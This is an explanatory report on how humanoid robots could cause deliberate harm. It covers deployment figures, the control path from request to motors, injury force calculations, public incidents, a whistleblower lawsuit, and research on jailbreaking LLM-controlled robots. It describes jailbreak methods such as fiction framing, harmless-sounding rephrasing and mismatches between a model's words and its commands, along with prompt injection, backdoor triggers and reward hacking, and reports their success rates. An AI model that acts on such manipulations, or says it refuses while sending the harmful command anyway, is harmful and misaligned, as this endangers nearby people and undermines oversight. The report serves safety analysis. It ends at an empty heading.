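# Humanoid robots and deliberate physical harm: misuse, hijacking, hacking and the attribution of deaths

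## What is a humanoid robot, and how does a request become a movement?

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape and is built to do many tasks in places made for people. It has two arms, a torso and usually a head with cameras, and it either walks on two legs or rolls on a wheeled base. The owner of a general-purpose humanoid can give it a new job in plain words, and AI models generate the movements, whereas an ordinary industrial arm stands behind a fence and repeats a motion that an engineer programmed.

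Those models also change how a robot could hurt someone. Humanoids are strong enough to injure or kill, and they increasingly work within reach of people who have no training with machines. Someone might persuade a robot to cause harm, break into its computers, or place text in view of its cameras. The path from request to movement, and who can interfere along the way, determine whether the robot's safety systems would prevent an injury and whether an investigator could later tell a deliberate act from a defect.

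### Which robots exist, and where they work

The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its data, reported in INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), show more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, for a nine-month total above 38,000. The firm counted 16,000 installations in all of 2025 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

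Chinese companies make most humanoid robots. AgiBot led the first half of 2026 with about 9,700 robots, ahead of Unitree with more than 7,000. Most of Unitree's were the small G1, which is popular in research and teaching. UBTECH sells its Walker S to car and electronics factories. UBTECH's market share rose from 4.4% in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter, when a new series of lifelike robots for receiving visitors lifted its sales.

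Other counts of first-half shipments differ. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's claim of more than 40,000 from China alone. Part of the gap may come from how each group defines a humanoid. Counterpoint's account of the humanoid market includes the Galbot S1, a two-armed machine on wheels for heavy loads, and another group could easily use a wider or narrower definition. The research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is safer to use.

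Many of these robots do little work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a number in the low thousands were working. According to Zhou, buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments in the first half of 2026 supports this, with entertainment, performance, research and training-data collection together accounting for more than 60%. Service and guidance made up about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that the firm Smart Analytics Global assigned more than 70% to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category is broad and could well include a robot that a shopping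 centre rents for a show.

The risk to bystanders depends more on where robots are used than on how many there are. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The Chinese park operator Chimelong may have close to 1,000 AgiBot robots among its visitors by the end of 2026.

American deployments are far smaller. Nexithon Technologies found that Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse robot Digit, reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its flagship customer. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, according to research firm Omdia's figures in Fortune (2026), and Tesla's Optimus is due to ship in 2027. Companies are only now starting to offer robots for private homes. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo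 o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that the Norwegian-American company 1X offers its home robot NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned to place the first ones in American homes in late 2026.

### The path from a request to a movement

Two surveys of robot security divide a humanoid's internal systems differently. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) sort them into seven layers. From the bottom up, these are the physical layer of motors and structure; sensing and perception; data processing, which runs the fast control loops; middleware, which carries messages between programs; decision-making; the application layer of task scripts; and the social interface, where people talk to the robot. They selected 89 of 530 papers and drew from them 39 attacks and 35 defences, each assigned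 to a layer.

They then scored three robots, SoftBank's social robot Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Digit, on how far their defences cover the attacks, weighted by risk. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. Most of the attacks come from experiments on other machines, such as factory arms, drones, cars and voice assistants, so it is often an inference that they would work on a humanoid. The layers are useful for identifying where interference is possible, but much less useful for estimating how often it would succeed.

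Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, follow the information instead. They write one turn of the robot's loop as

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

where u is the user's request, m the robot's memory and other background text, and o the raw output of its sensors at time t. From these the software builds s, a description of the scene. Then come h, the model's internal reasoning, p, a plan, and a, a command that the robot can execute. The command changes r, the state of the robot's body, and x, the state of the room. The sensors pick up the new state and the loop starts again. At each arrow the information passes to a stage with more power over the body, which is why Liu and colleagues treat the arrows as trust boundaries.

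Suppose someone at home says "bring me the glass". Designs vary, and some makers merge stages that others keep separate, but the request usually goes through the following stages.

A request enters through a microphone or a phone app, and speech software turns any sound into text. An app also supplies an account name, which is some evidence of who is asking, though anyone with the owner's password can use the app. A voice alone is much weaker evidence, since anyone within earshot can speak to the robot. In some experiments collected by Surve and colleagues, researchers gave commands to voice assistants using sound that people cannot hear or laser light through a closed window.

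The text then often goes to a cloud service, because the largest AI models need more computing power than a battery-powered robot can easily carry. The service may add earlier conversations, saved notes about the household, or documents it has looked up. At this stage the provider's staff, an intruder in the provider's systems, or someone on a badly protected network could read or change the data. Stored notes deserve more attention from researchers, because a false entry can influence many later tasks. Only 2 of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues gathered deal with memory and background text.

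Meanwhile, the cameras and depth sensors supply a view of the kitchen. A vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text and produces text, can use this view to locate a glass beside the sink. Anyone who can put something in view can alter this input in two ways. One is to corrupt the picture itself with a specially designed pattern or a beam of light, so that the software misses an object or detects one that does not exist. In one experiment on LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, researchers removed about 90% of the points belonging to chosen obstacles with a 92.7% success rate, which hid moving pedestrians. The other is to show a printed sign, which leaves the picture intact and which the model reads correctly but wrongly treats as an order.

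The planner, the part of the software that breaks a request into steps, produces a plan such as "walk to the sink, grasp the glass, return, hand it over." The planner may be a language model or a vision-language model, and its output may be ordinary text or a short program. Someone can change the plan without direct access to the planner by giving the robot a false request, memory or scene. But engineers can check a written plan before the robot moves.

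In older designs, the planner calls entries in a skill library, a set of ready-made movements such as "walk to" or "grasp". The library limits the damage a bad plan can do, because the robot can't continue with a plan that needs a skill it lacks. Newer designs use a vision-language-action model (VLA), an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. Some VLAs also do the planning, so there may be no readable plan to check. Galbot has built its own VLAs for factories, and Counterpoint describes a wider move to combine VLAs with models that predict how a scene will change.

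Whoever trains or supplies a VLA can alter its behaviour before the robot reaches a customer. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in a VLM that controlled a UR3e robotic arm. The arm worked normally until a particular everyday object came into view, then made a movement the researchers had chosen.

Movement commands pass through the middleware, often a package called ROS 2, to the balance and joint controllers. These programs combine the commands with readings of joint angles, acceleration and tilt, and recalculate every 1 to 10 milliseconds. A cloud service is too far away to respond that quickly, so the controllers run on the robot. When researchers made other software compete for processor time on the small research humanoid ROBOTIS OP3, its 1,000-times-a-second balance loop missed its deadlines and the robot fell. An attacker who wants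 to alter data at this stage normally needs access to the robot's computers or internal network, or a way to disturb its sensors. Many robots also have a safety filter, software that alters commands to avoid collisions, somewhere between the planner or controller and the motors.

Finally, the motor electronics turn the commands into current, and the arm moves. Someone with a screwdriver and a few minutes alone with the robot could tamper with its wiring, sensors or firmware, the software stored in the hardware. Surve and colleagues stress that humanoids have no protective perimeter and stand in hospitals, shops and public places where strangers can touch them. Tampering at this level also affects the higher levels of control. False readings from a joint can distort the robot's estimate of its own position, so that a sound plan produces the wrong movement.

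### Remote operators and remote updates

Two connections bypass much of this path. The first is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. NEO depends on it. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes an operator in a virtual-reality headset steering the work of a robot already on sale, and Mielnik reported that operators would control it at first because it could not yet work fully on its own. The operator receives the camera images and sends back movements, taking over the planner's job and at least part of the VLA's.

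Remote operation lets a stranger see inside the home and control the robot's hands. It also relies on an account and a network link that someone else might take over. After an injury, investigators would first need to establish whether the operator or the AI was controlling the robot at that moment, and a video of the robot alone might not show this.

The second connection carries software updates. Makers send robots new programs and models over the internet and receive telemetry, a stream of operating data. An update can replace almost anything on the path, from the VLA down to the motor firmware, so a maker can repair a dangerous defect in thousands of homes within days. A single intruder could also use this channel to reach a whole fleet, as could one who broke into the cloud service or hid a trigger in a model that many robots share. Digital signatures certify an update as genuine, but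 they help only as long as the maker protects the signing keys. Surve and colleagues point to research in which attackers could steal those keys, or slip code into the process that builds an update, so that robots would accept a malicious version as the maker's own.

### Safety and security

Engineers distinguish between safety and security. Safety is protection against accidents, such as those caused by a worn gearbox, a misread obstacle or a program that crashes. Security is protection against people who want the robot to fail or to do something its owner would not allow. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot whose vision software misses an obstacle. This is a safety failure if the software made an ordinary error, but an attack if someone put up a pattern designed to make it miss the obstacle, even though the collision may look identical.

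The distinction affects how much we can rely on a safety test. A safety engineer can estimate how often a sensor fails and add a second one, assuming that both will rarely fail together. But an adversary can disable both when a person is standing closest. A robot with an excellent accident record may therefore have poor security. For every incident, Liu and colleagues recommend separately recording the adversary (if any), the first boundary that failed, the adversary's goal, and the physical result.

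### Five causes of a harmful movement

Suppose now that the robot strikes the person who asked for the glass. Broadly, the cause could be any of five things.

A fault is an unintended defect in software, hardware or design. In one dangerous fault in ROS 2, a program could, under certain timing, pick up a message before another program had finished writing it, and so act on old or partial data. Surve and colleagues list this among the attacks because an adversary might provoke it, but it can also happen without one.

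Misuse by an authorised user means that the owner, or someone else with permission to give orders, asks the robot to cause harm. If the model refuses, that person may try a jailbreak, a request worded so that an AI model does what its developers trained it to refuse. Even if the model complies, the planner must still produce a workable plan, and the body must be able to carry it out.

Intrusion is unauthorised access to the robot's computers, app or cloud service. The most serious form gives the intruder root access, which is full control of a computer's operating system. With root access on the right computer, an intruder may be able to bypass the AI models and send commands directly to the controllers. A hidden trigger planted in a model before sale is also best classed as intrusion, because someone without authority has altered the robot's software.

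Someone can give a robot instructions through prompt injection, in which an AI model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. The text may be in a web page or a stored document. If someone places printed, written or projected text in the robot's surroundings, the attack is called environmental prompt injection. The attacker needs no password or permission to give orders, and the robot's cameras and computers may all be working properly.

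The last possibility is that the AI model controlling the robot itself makes a harmful choice, without any ordinary defect and without anyone asking for harm. The evidence from robots is thin. Surve and colleagues cite CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI system trained to score points kept hitting the same bonus targets and never finished the race. They also imagine a home robot that is rewarded for staying active near its charging dock and so spins there. Neither example involves an injury, and an engineer could reasonably call such behaviour a fault in the training. This possibility still deserves its own entry because an investigator who searched the code for an error might find every program running as written.

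| Cause | Stage where it first enters | Who acts | What could happen to the request for a glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Any stage | Nobody intends harm | An outdated joint reading makes the arm swing too far |
| Misuse by an authorised user | Microphone, app or teleoperation link | The owner, a permitted user or an operator | The user tells the robot to throw the glass at someone |
| Intrusion | App, cloud service, updates, or the robot's own computers | An outsider, or an insider who exceeds their authority | Someone replaces the arm's commands during the handover |
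| Injected instructions | Cameras, microphone, memory or retrieved documents | Anyone who can place text where the model will read it | Text in the kitchen changes what the robot does with the glass |
| Harmful choice by the AI model | Planner or VLA | Nobody asks for harm | The model pushes a person aside because its training rewarded speed |

Causes can also combine. A thief who steals the owner's password and then uses a jailbreak has committed an intrusion, although the robot's records may show only a request from the owner's account. An intruder may also exploit a fault that the maker already knew about. Liu and colleagues classify such chains by the first boundary the attack crosses and list the later stages separately. An investigator has to start from the injury and trace back through motors, controllers and models to the point of entry, using whatever data the robot, the app and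 the cloud service kept.

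## How badly can a humanoid robot hurt someone?

A humanoid robot can injure a person by hitting them, crushing them against something, falling on them, or misusing an object such as a knife or a kettle. Engineers use a standard formula to calculate the force of a blow and compare the result with a table of limits. Both the formula and the table come from factories, where the robot is usually a single arm on a fixed base, and neither covers a robot falling on someone or burning them with hot oil.

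### Blows, crushing and falls

Contact standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguish between transient and quasi-static contact. In transient contact, the person can recoil, as when a robot's arm hits their shoulder in open space. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body against another surface, such as a wall or a worktop. Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*, a guide from a supplier of robot-safety test equipment, explains that the limits are lower for quasi-static contact because sustained force does more damage to tissue.

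A robot's joint torque gives a rough idea of how hard it can squeeze. Dividing this turning force by the distance from the joint gives the push at that point. Unitree's small G1 weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kg) and its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres, according to figures quoted in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). A torque of 100 newton metres gives a steady push of 200 newtons (N) half a metre from the joint, about the weight of a 20 kg sack. Even a robot the size of a child could pin someone's hand or neck painfully.

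Full-sized humanoids carry more energy when they walk. Figure AI's older Figure 01 weighs 60 kg, moves at 1.2 metres per second and can carry 20 kg, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies. At that speed its kinetic energy is about 43 joules, or 58 with a full load, compared with 1.5 joules for a 3 kg arm swinging at 1 metre per second.

A fall releases far more energy. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, and even an emergency stop can bring it down. If a robot with the height and weight of Figure 01 toppled like a rigid pole, its head would be moving at about 4.5 m/s a metre above the floor, roughly the height of a four-year-old's head, and at about 7 m/s when it reached the ground. A real robot would probably fold at the joints or try to catch itself, so these speeds are rough estimates.

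A robot can reduce the danger of falling on someone by kneeling, because it then has much less far to fall. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. A robot on the ground may still be dangerous because of its electrical system. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks.

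### The formula for a blow

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four ways of sharing the space, of which only power and force limiting accounts for the robot touching someone. In 2025 ISO copied the specification's contact limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the model behind those limits.

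In the model, the robot is a single mass, m₁, moving at speed v, and the body part is a second mass, m₂, at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the skin and flesh. m₁ is the robot's effective mass, the inertia a person would feel at the point of contact in the direction of the blow. It depends on the robot's pose and is usually much less than the robot's total mass.

The spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is m₁v/(m₁ + m₂). Comparing the kinetic energy at the start with the kinetic energy at this moment gives the energy that has gone into the spring:

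ΔK = ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring under a force F stores energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(μk)

A robot arm with an effective mass of 3 kg that hits someone's forehead at 1 m/s, a fairly gentle swing, would exert a peak force of about 517 N. That is about four times the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the forehead, which is 130 N. The calculation uses the specification's head mass of 4.4 kg, which gives a reduced mass of 1.78 kg. It also uses a stiffness of 150 N/mm for the skull and forehead, which Inmotion lists as the highest of the specification's 15 body regions. To stay within the limit, the arm would have to move at no more than 0.25 m/s, which is slow for household work.

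| Situation | Speed | Effective mass of the robot | Peak force on the forehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 m/s | 3 kg | 517 N |
| A slower arm | 0.25 m/s | 3 kg | 129 N |
| A faster arm | 2 m/s | 3 kg | 1,035 N |
| More of the robot's weight behind the blow | 1 m/s | 30 kg | 759 N |
| The head is against a wall and cannot recoil | 1 m/s | 3 kg | 671 N |

Speed matters more than weight. Doubling the speed doubles the force, but a tenfold increase in the robot's effective mass raises it by less than half, because a free head is light and gets pushed away. The force is higher if the head is against a wall and can't move away. The model also assumes that the motors stop pushing at contact. If they keep pushing, they add a clamping force to the first impact.

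Softer parts of the body receive less force from the same arm. The belly has a stiffness of 10 N/mm, so the formula gives at most 173 N at 1 m/s, however heavy the person is. But a lower force does not always mean a milder injury. The front of the neck is as soft as the belly in the specification, and Inmotion gives it the highest injury severity.

The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the person, so someone who runs into a stationary arm can be hurt as badly as someone the arm hits. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could possibly do to remain "safe" in that case, and conclude that safety depends on the surroundings, the task and the person as well as the robot.

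### From pain to broken bones

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 mark the point where contact starts to hurt. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person first felt pain. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification generally allows at least twice the clamping limit, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. Even if that doubling applied to the forehead, the 517 N blow would be about twice the doubled limit.

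According to the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019), most of these numbers are provisional, because ISO had no complete set of verified limits when it published the specification. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues also call most of the limits preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. In preliminary results from its own pain study, Fraunhofer IFF listed forces of 110 N and 140 N for the forehead, so 130 N is at least a reasonable figure for healthy adults. For homes, the bigger problem is that the Mainz sample included no children or frail people, so a limit that prevents pain in a factory worker might still allow a fracture in an 85-year-old.

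Breaking a skull takes much more force than causing pain. In impact tests on cadavers, many from the 1960s and 1970s, foreheads generally fractured at around 4,000 N and cheekbones at about a quarter of that. The 517 N blow would hurt and could easily knock someone over, but it probably would not break the forehead. The same arm would have to move at almost 8 m/s to reach 4,000 N. That calculation uses the model beyond the purpose ISO adopted it for, since the stiffness values describe tissue at the pain threshold.

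The force from a fall is much closer to the fracture range. If a 60 kg robot topples like a uniform pole, the effective mass at its head is a third of its total mass, or 20 kg. At 4.5 m/s, the formula gives about 3,300 N on the head of someone in its path. Padding or a glancing contact would greatly reduce this force, while a hard edge would concentrate it and make the injury worse. A tall robot that loses its balance beside a child seems more likely to cause a severe head injury than an arm moving at ordinary household speeds.

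Engineers also predict head injuries from acceleration. *Requirements for Safe Robots*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, reviews several measures based on it, including the Head Injury Criterion, which car makers use in crash tests. The paper points out that two robotics papers from 2004 entered acceleration in metres per second squared, while the criterion uses multiples of gravity. Because the criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this mistake makes the score about 300 times too high. It is therefore worth checking the units before quoting an injury score from the early robotics literature.

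### Harm through objects

A robot holding a knife needs very little strength to hurt someone, because the tip of the blade concentrates the force on a tiny area. A push of 50 N is well within the forehead limit for force, but on a point of one square millimetre it exerts a pressure of 5,000 N per square centimetre, compared with Fraunhofer IFF's preliminary forehead values of 130 and 190 N per square centimetre. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a test, shared at the 2026 robotics conference IROS, in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. The test shows that an attacker can turn an ordinary tool into a weapon without making the robot stronger.

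A humanoid robot can also hurt someone without touching them. It could spill boiling water on a child, give someone the wrong pills, leave a gas tap open, or block a door during a fire. The force readings from its arm might look normal, because pouring water over a person takes the same movement as pouring it into a cup. Some of these injuries would appear hours later, when the robot was doing something else.

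Lighter limbs and softer padding reduce the harm from blows and falls, but not the harm from hot water or medicine. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 partly reflects this. As Zanella and colleagues explain, it no longer classes any robot as collaborative in itself, and engineers can validate only a particular application. An arm that is acceptable for handing over a towel may be unacceptable for handing over a bread knife. Validating each application works in a factory, where the list of tasks is short, but the owner of a general-purpose humanoid can invent a new task every day, and nobody can test them all in advance.

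### Incidents in public

In a video that spread in early June 2026, a Unitree G1 in a clown wig does a spinning kick at a public demonstration in China's Xinjiang region and hits a small boy in the stomach. The boy doubles over and falls, but was not seriously hurt, according to Prada. Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, describes an ordinary show attended by children and adults, and asks who is to blame.

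According to the subheading of Prada's article, engineers said the robot was working "as intended". The article names no engineer and quotes no statement from Unitree, so this is weak evidence of what the maker thinks. The claim is still plausible, because a robot running a set routine may kick at the right moment and in the right direction whether or not someone is standing there. In that case the failure lay with whoever let the audience stand so close, or with a design that allows a high kick without first checking for people. We can't work out how hard the kick was from joint torque alone, because the peak force depends on the speed and effective mass of the foot.

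In an earlier video, from February 2025, Unitree's larger H1 lurched towards spectators behind a barrier at a festival in China, and staff pulled it back. In another, from May 2025, an H1 thrashed its arms and legs while hanging from a small crane, with two people close by. News reports mentioned no injuries in either case. Both incidents looked like faults, but video alone can't rule out interference with the robots' commands.

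Two more cases come from the autumn of 2026. Heute's *KI-Roboter kickt Fernsteuerung aus Hand von Entwickler* (2026) describes a demonstration in China in which a humanoid suddenly kicked the remote control out of a developer's hand. That could be serious if the remote was also the quickest way to stop the robot. Jonniaux's *Un robot humanoïde accusé d'agression sexuelle sur une adolescente* (2026) reported in October that police in Cologne were investigating an allegation that a humanoid had sexually assaulted a teenage girl. Contact limits are of little use against sexual assault, which need not involve painful force.

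### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most detailed public claims about how hard a humanoid can hit come from a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. Figure denies this, and the claims below are also allegations.

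In July 2025, according to the complaint, Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02, the successor to the Figure 01. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the results, in which the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

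The two comparisons are hard to check because Gizmodo's extracts don't give the force in newtons or specify which pain threshold Gruendel used. Twenty times the 130 N forehead limit would be 2,600 N. Half of that is 1,300 N, enough to break a cheekbone but well below the usual figure for a forehead. If Gruendel started from the doubled limit for brief impacts, the force would be 5,200 N, which is above the usual forehead figure but less than twice as high. The 3 kg arm in the earlier example would need to move at about 5 m/s to deliver 2,600 N. The claim that the blow is dangerous is believable, but the claim about the skull depends on where the robot hits and how small the contact area is. Raw test data that included the speed, the contact surface and the stiffness of the measuring device would settle most of this.

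The complaint also describes a near miss in which a malfunctioning robot, with an employee standing next to it, punched a refrigerator and left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, adds that another robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking a person in the head, and that the robots could not reliably sense when someone was near. Gruendel alleges that there was no formal system for reporting incidents when he arrived, and that he later created an anonymous survey for staff to report injuries and near misses. According to Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, some employees took their worries directly to Gruendel instead. The complaint alleges that the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked.

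Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings and several weeks after raising his salary by $10,000 a year. Gruendel says the company cited a change in business direction. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, summarises his three claims, which are all under California law although the case is in a federal court. Two rest on sections of the state's Labor Code that protect workers who report suspected violations or complain about working conditions. One of these sections presumes retaliation if the dismissal comes within 90 days of the complaint, though the employer can try to rebut the presumption. The third claim is wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Gruendel is seeking lost pay, damages and penalties.

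Figure says it fired Gruendel for poor work and that his allegations are "falsehoods" which it will disprove in court. It gave Landes the same statement, and *The Steel-Door Warning* added it in an update on 23 April 2026. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling or settlement by early December 2026. Even a verdict for Gruendel might leave the force measurements unresolved, because a court can find that an employer retaliated against a worker without deciding how hard its robot hits.

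### Deaths

As of early December 2026, there are no known reports of a humanoid robot killing anyone, although industrial robots have killed workers. This is only partly reassuring, because most humanoids still go to shows and research, where handlers are often present, and few are in private homes. Nobody has published the total hours that humanoids have spent within reach of people, so there is no way to calculate their injury rate or compare it with that of other machines. Makers could close this gap by publishing those hours along with every injury and near miss.

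## Can a person talk the robot into doing harm?

A person can often talk a robot into doing harm. In published tests, researchers have used ordinary speech or text to make a robot dog switch off its obstacle avoidance and a robotic arm stab a doll. They did not need to steal passwords or change any software. The speaker could be the owner, someone else in the household, or a passer-by if the robot accepts commands from any voice.

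The first obstacle is the planner's training. Developers train large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, and VLMs to refuse harmful requests. But *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) notes that this training happens almost entirely in chat and virtual environments. Much of it doesn't carry over to a robot.

### Why a robot refuses an order and then carries it out

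A chatbot can judge many requests by their wording, because instructions for a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, but a robot also has to consider its surroundings. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether a command to walk forward is harmful depends on whether a person is in the way. Someone can therefore remove every alarming word from a request and still get the same movement.

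One way to talk a robot into doing harm is to present the request as fiction. Models learn to help with novels and film scripts, in which people often hurt each other, and a chatbot that accepts such a request produces only a violent scene in text. If the model's output controls motors, the robot acts out the scene. The story changes how the model classifies the request without changing how the robot moves.

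A person can also describe the harmful act as a series of innocent-sounding steps. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that refused to poison someone but accepted a plain description of the movement that would do it. The paper attributes this to the model's weak grasp of consequences. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in chatbots. All four chatbots tested rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but two accepted a task that amounted to it, taking regular photographs of a shower room.

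A robot may carry out a harmful request even if it refuses aloud. A planner often produces a spoken reply and a machine-readable command at the same time, and the two can disagree. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, set up as a robot's planner, to attack someone with a knife, its spoken reply was an apologetic refusal, but its command contained the knife movement.

A similar gap appears when a model is asked to locate something in a picture, which a robot must do before it can reach for an object. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they asked for a written answer or a location. The models refused requests for locations 31 to 59 percentage points less often, depending on the subject, and adding safety instructions did not close the gap.

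VLAs are no safer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that Jones and colleagues could use jailbreak text to make commonly used VLAs produce any movement in their range, and that the effect often lasted well beyond the first command.

### The early experiments

Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built RoboPAIR, a program that searches for a wording the robot will accept. It extends PAIR, an earlier attack on chatbots in which one LLM writes a request, the target answers, and another LLM scores the answer so the first can try again. Against robots, PAIR tended to produce tutorials, or commands the robot did not have. RoboPAIR gives the attacking LLM a list of the robot's real commands and adds another LLM to check that the resulting code would run.

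The researchers tried this on three systems. They had full access to Dolphins, a self-driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia. They knew how the planner worked on the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, but could not alter its lower-level controls. They could only speak to Unitree's Go2 robot dog through an app. On each system, they tried seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, five times each.

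| Successes out of 35 | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeat request with fewer details of the harm | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed, hand-written wording | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The widely reported perfect scores mean different things for different systems. Dolphins was shown short video clips and never drove a vehicle. A test counted as a success if it wrote a plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it. The Go2 did move, but its "bomb delivery" consisted of walking forward a metre and sitting down, which anyone could make it do with a remote control. The tests show that the language model would not prevent such an act, but they give little evidence about whether the robot could carry out a difficult one.

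The second and third rows of the table are more worrying than the last. A fixed wording worked on the Go2 in 31 of 35 trials. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, objects that attacks like RoboPAIR take a lot of computing and need significant access to the target, but that is fair only for the automated search. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks are necessary. They also prepared the Go2 attacks in advance on OpenAI's models and then read them aloud, so an attacker would not have to stand in front of the robot trying phrase after phrase.

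They also got the Go2 to turn off its obstacle avoidance, because its language model had access to a command for doing so. A maker can correct this design mistake by not giving the model access to such commands.

In BadRobot, Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests for robotic arms and tried three approaches: role-play, exploiting mismatches between the model's words and its commands, and rephrasing the act so that it sounded harmless. With GPT-4-turbo as the planner, direct requests succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 83% for role-play, 66% for exploiting mismatches and 65% for rephrasing. For requests involving physical harm, role-play raised success from 24% to 92%. The three approaches succeeded less often with GPT-4o, averaging 45% to 54%.

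Jailbreaks circulated for chatbots worked less often than asking directly for the harmful action. They succeeded between 1% and 14% of the time, because the model accepted the harmful request but responded as a chatbot, with text instead of robot actions. This protection is accidental, and a jailbreak written for robots removes it.

The attacks succeeded in 69% of trials on real robot arms, compared with 23% for direct requests, with 35 trials per attack. Zhang and colleagues tried a defence that compares the model's words with its commands. On one small model, it cut the mismatch attack's success rate from 36% to 21% but barely affected rephrasing, where the words and commands agree. Separate guardrail software does better. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that every product it tested substantially reduced harmful outcomes.

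Azeem and colleagues' study is the most widely reported of the three and the furthest from testing a real robot. They told four chatbots available in December 2023 to imagine controlling a robot and to rate tasks in a table, including 31 harmful ones. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, rated 10 of the harmful tasks acceptable and 13 feasible. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 rated 8 acceptable and 17 feasible, Google's Gemini rated 3 acceptable and 7 feasible, and Microsoft's Copilot rated 1 acceptable and 4 feasible. Each chatbot rated each task once in each of two versions of the test.

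King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), the press release for the journal version, describes robots receiving instructions in a kitchen or an older person's home. The harmful-task test involved no robots, and the chatbots tested were almost two years old when the press release came out. Azeem and colleagues call a system unsafe if it fails even once. That rule is sensible for certifying a product, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would obey a harmful instruction.

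### Robot dogs in 2026

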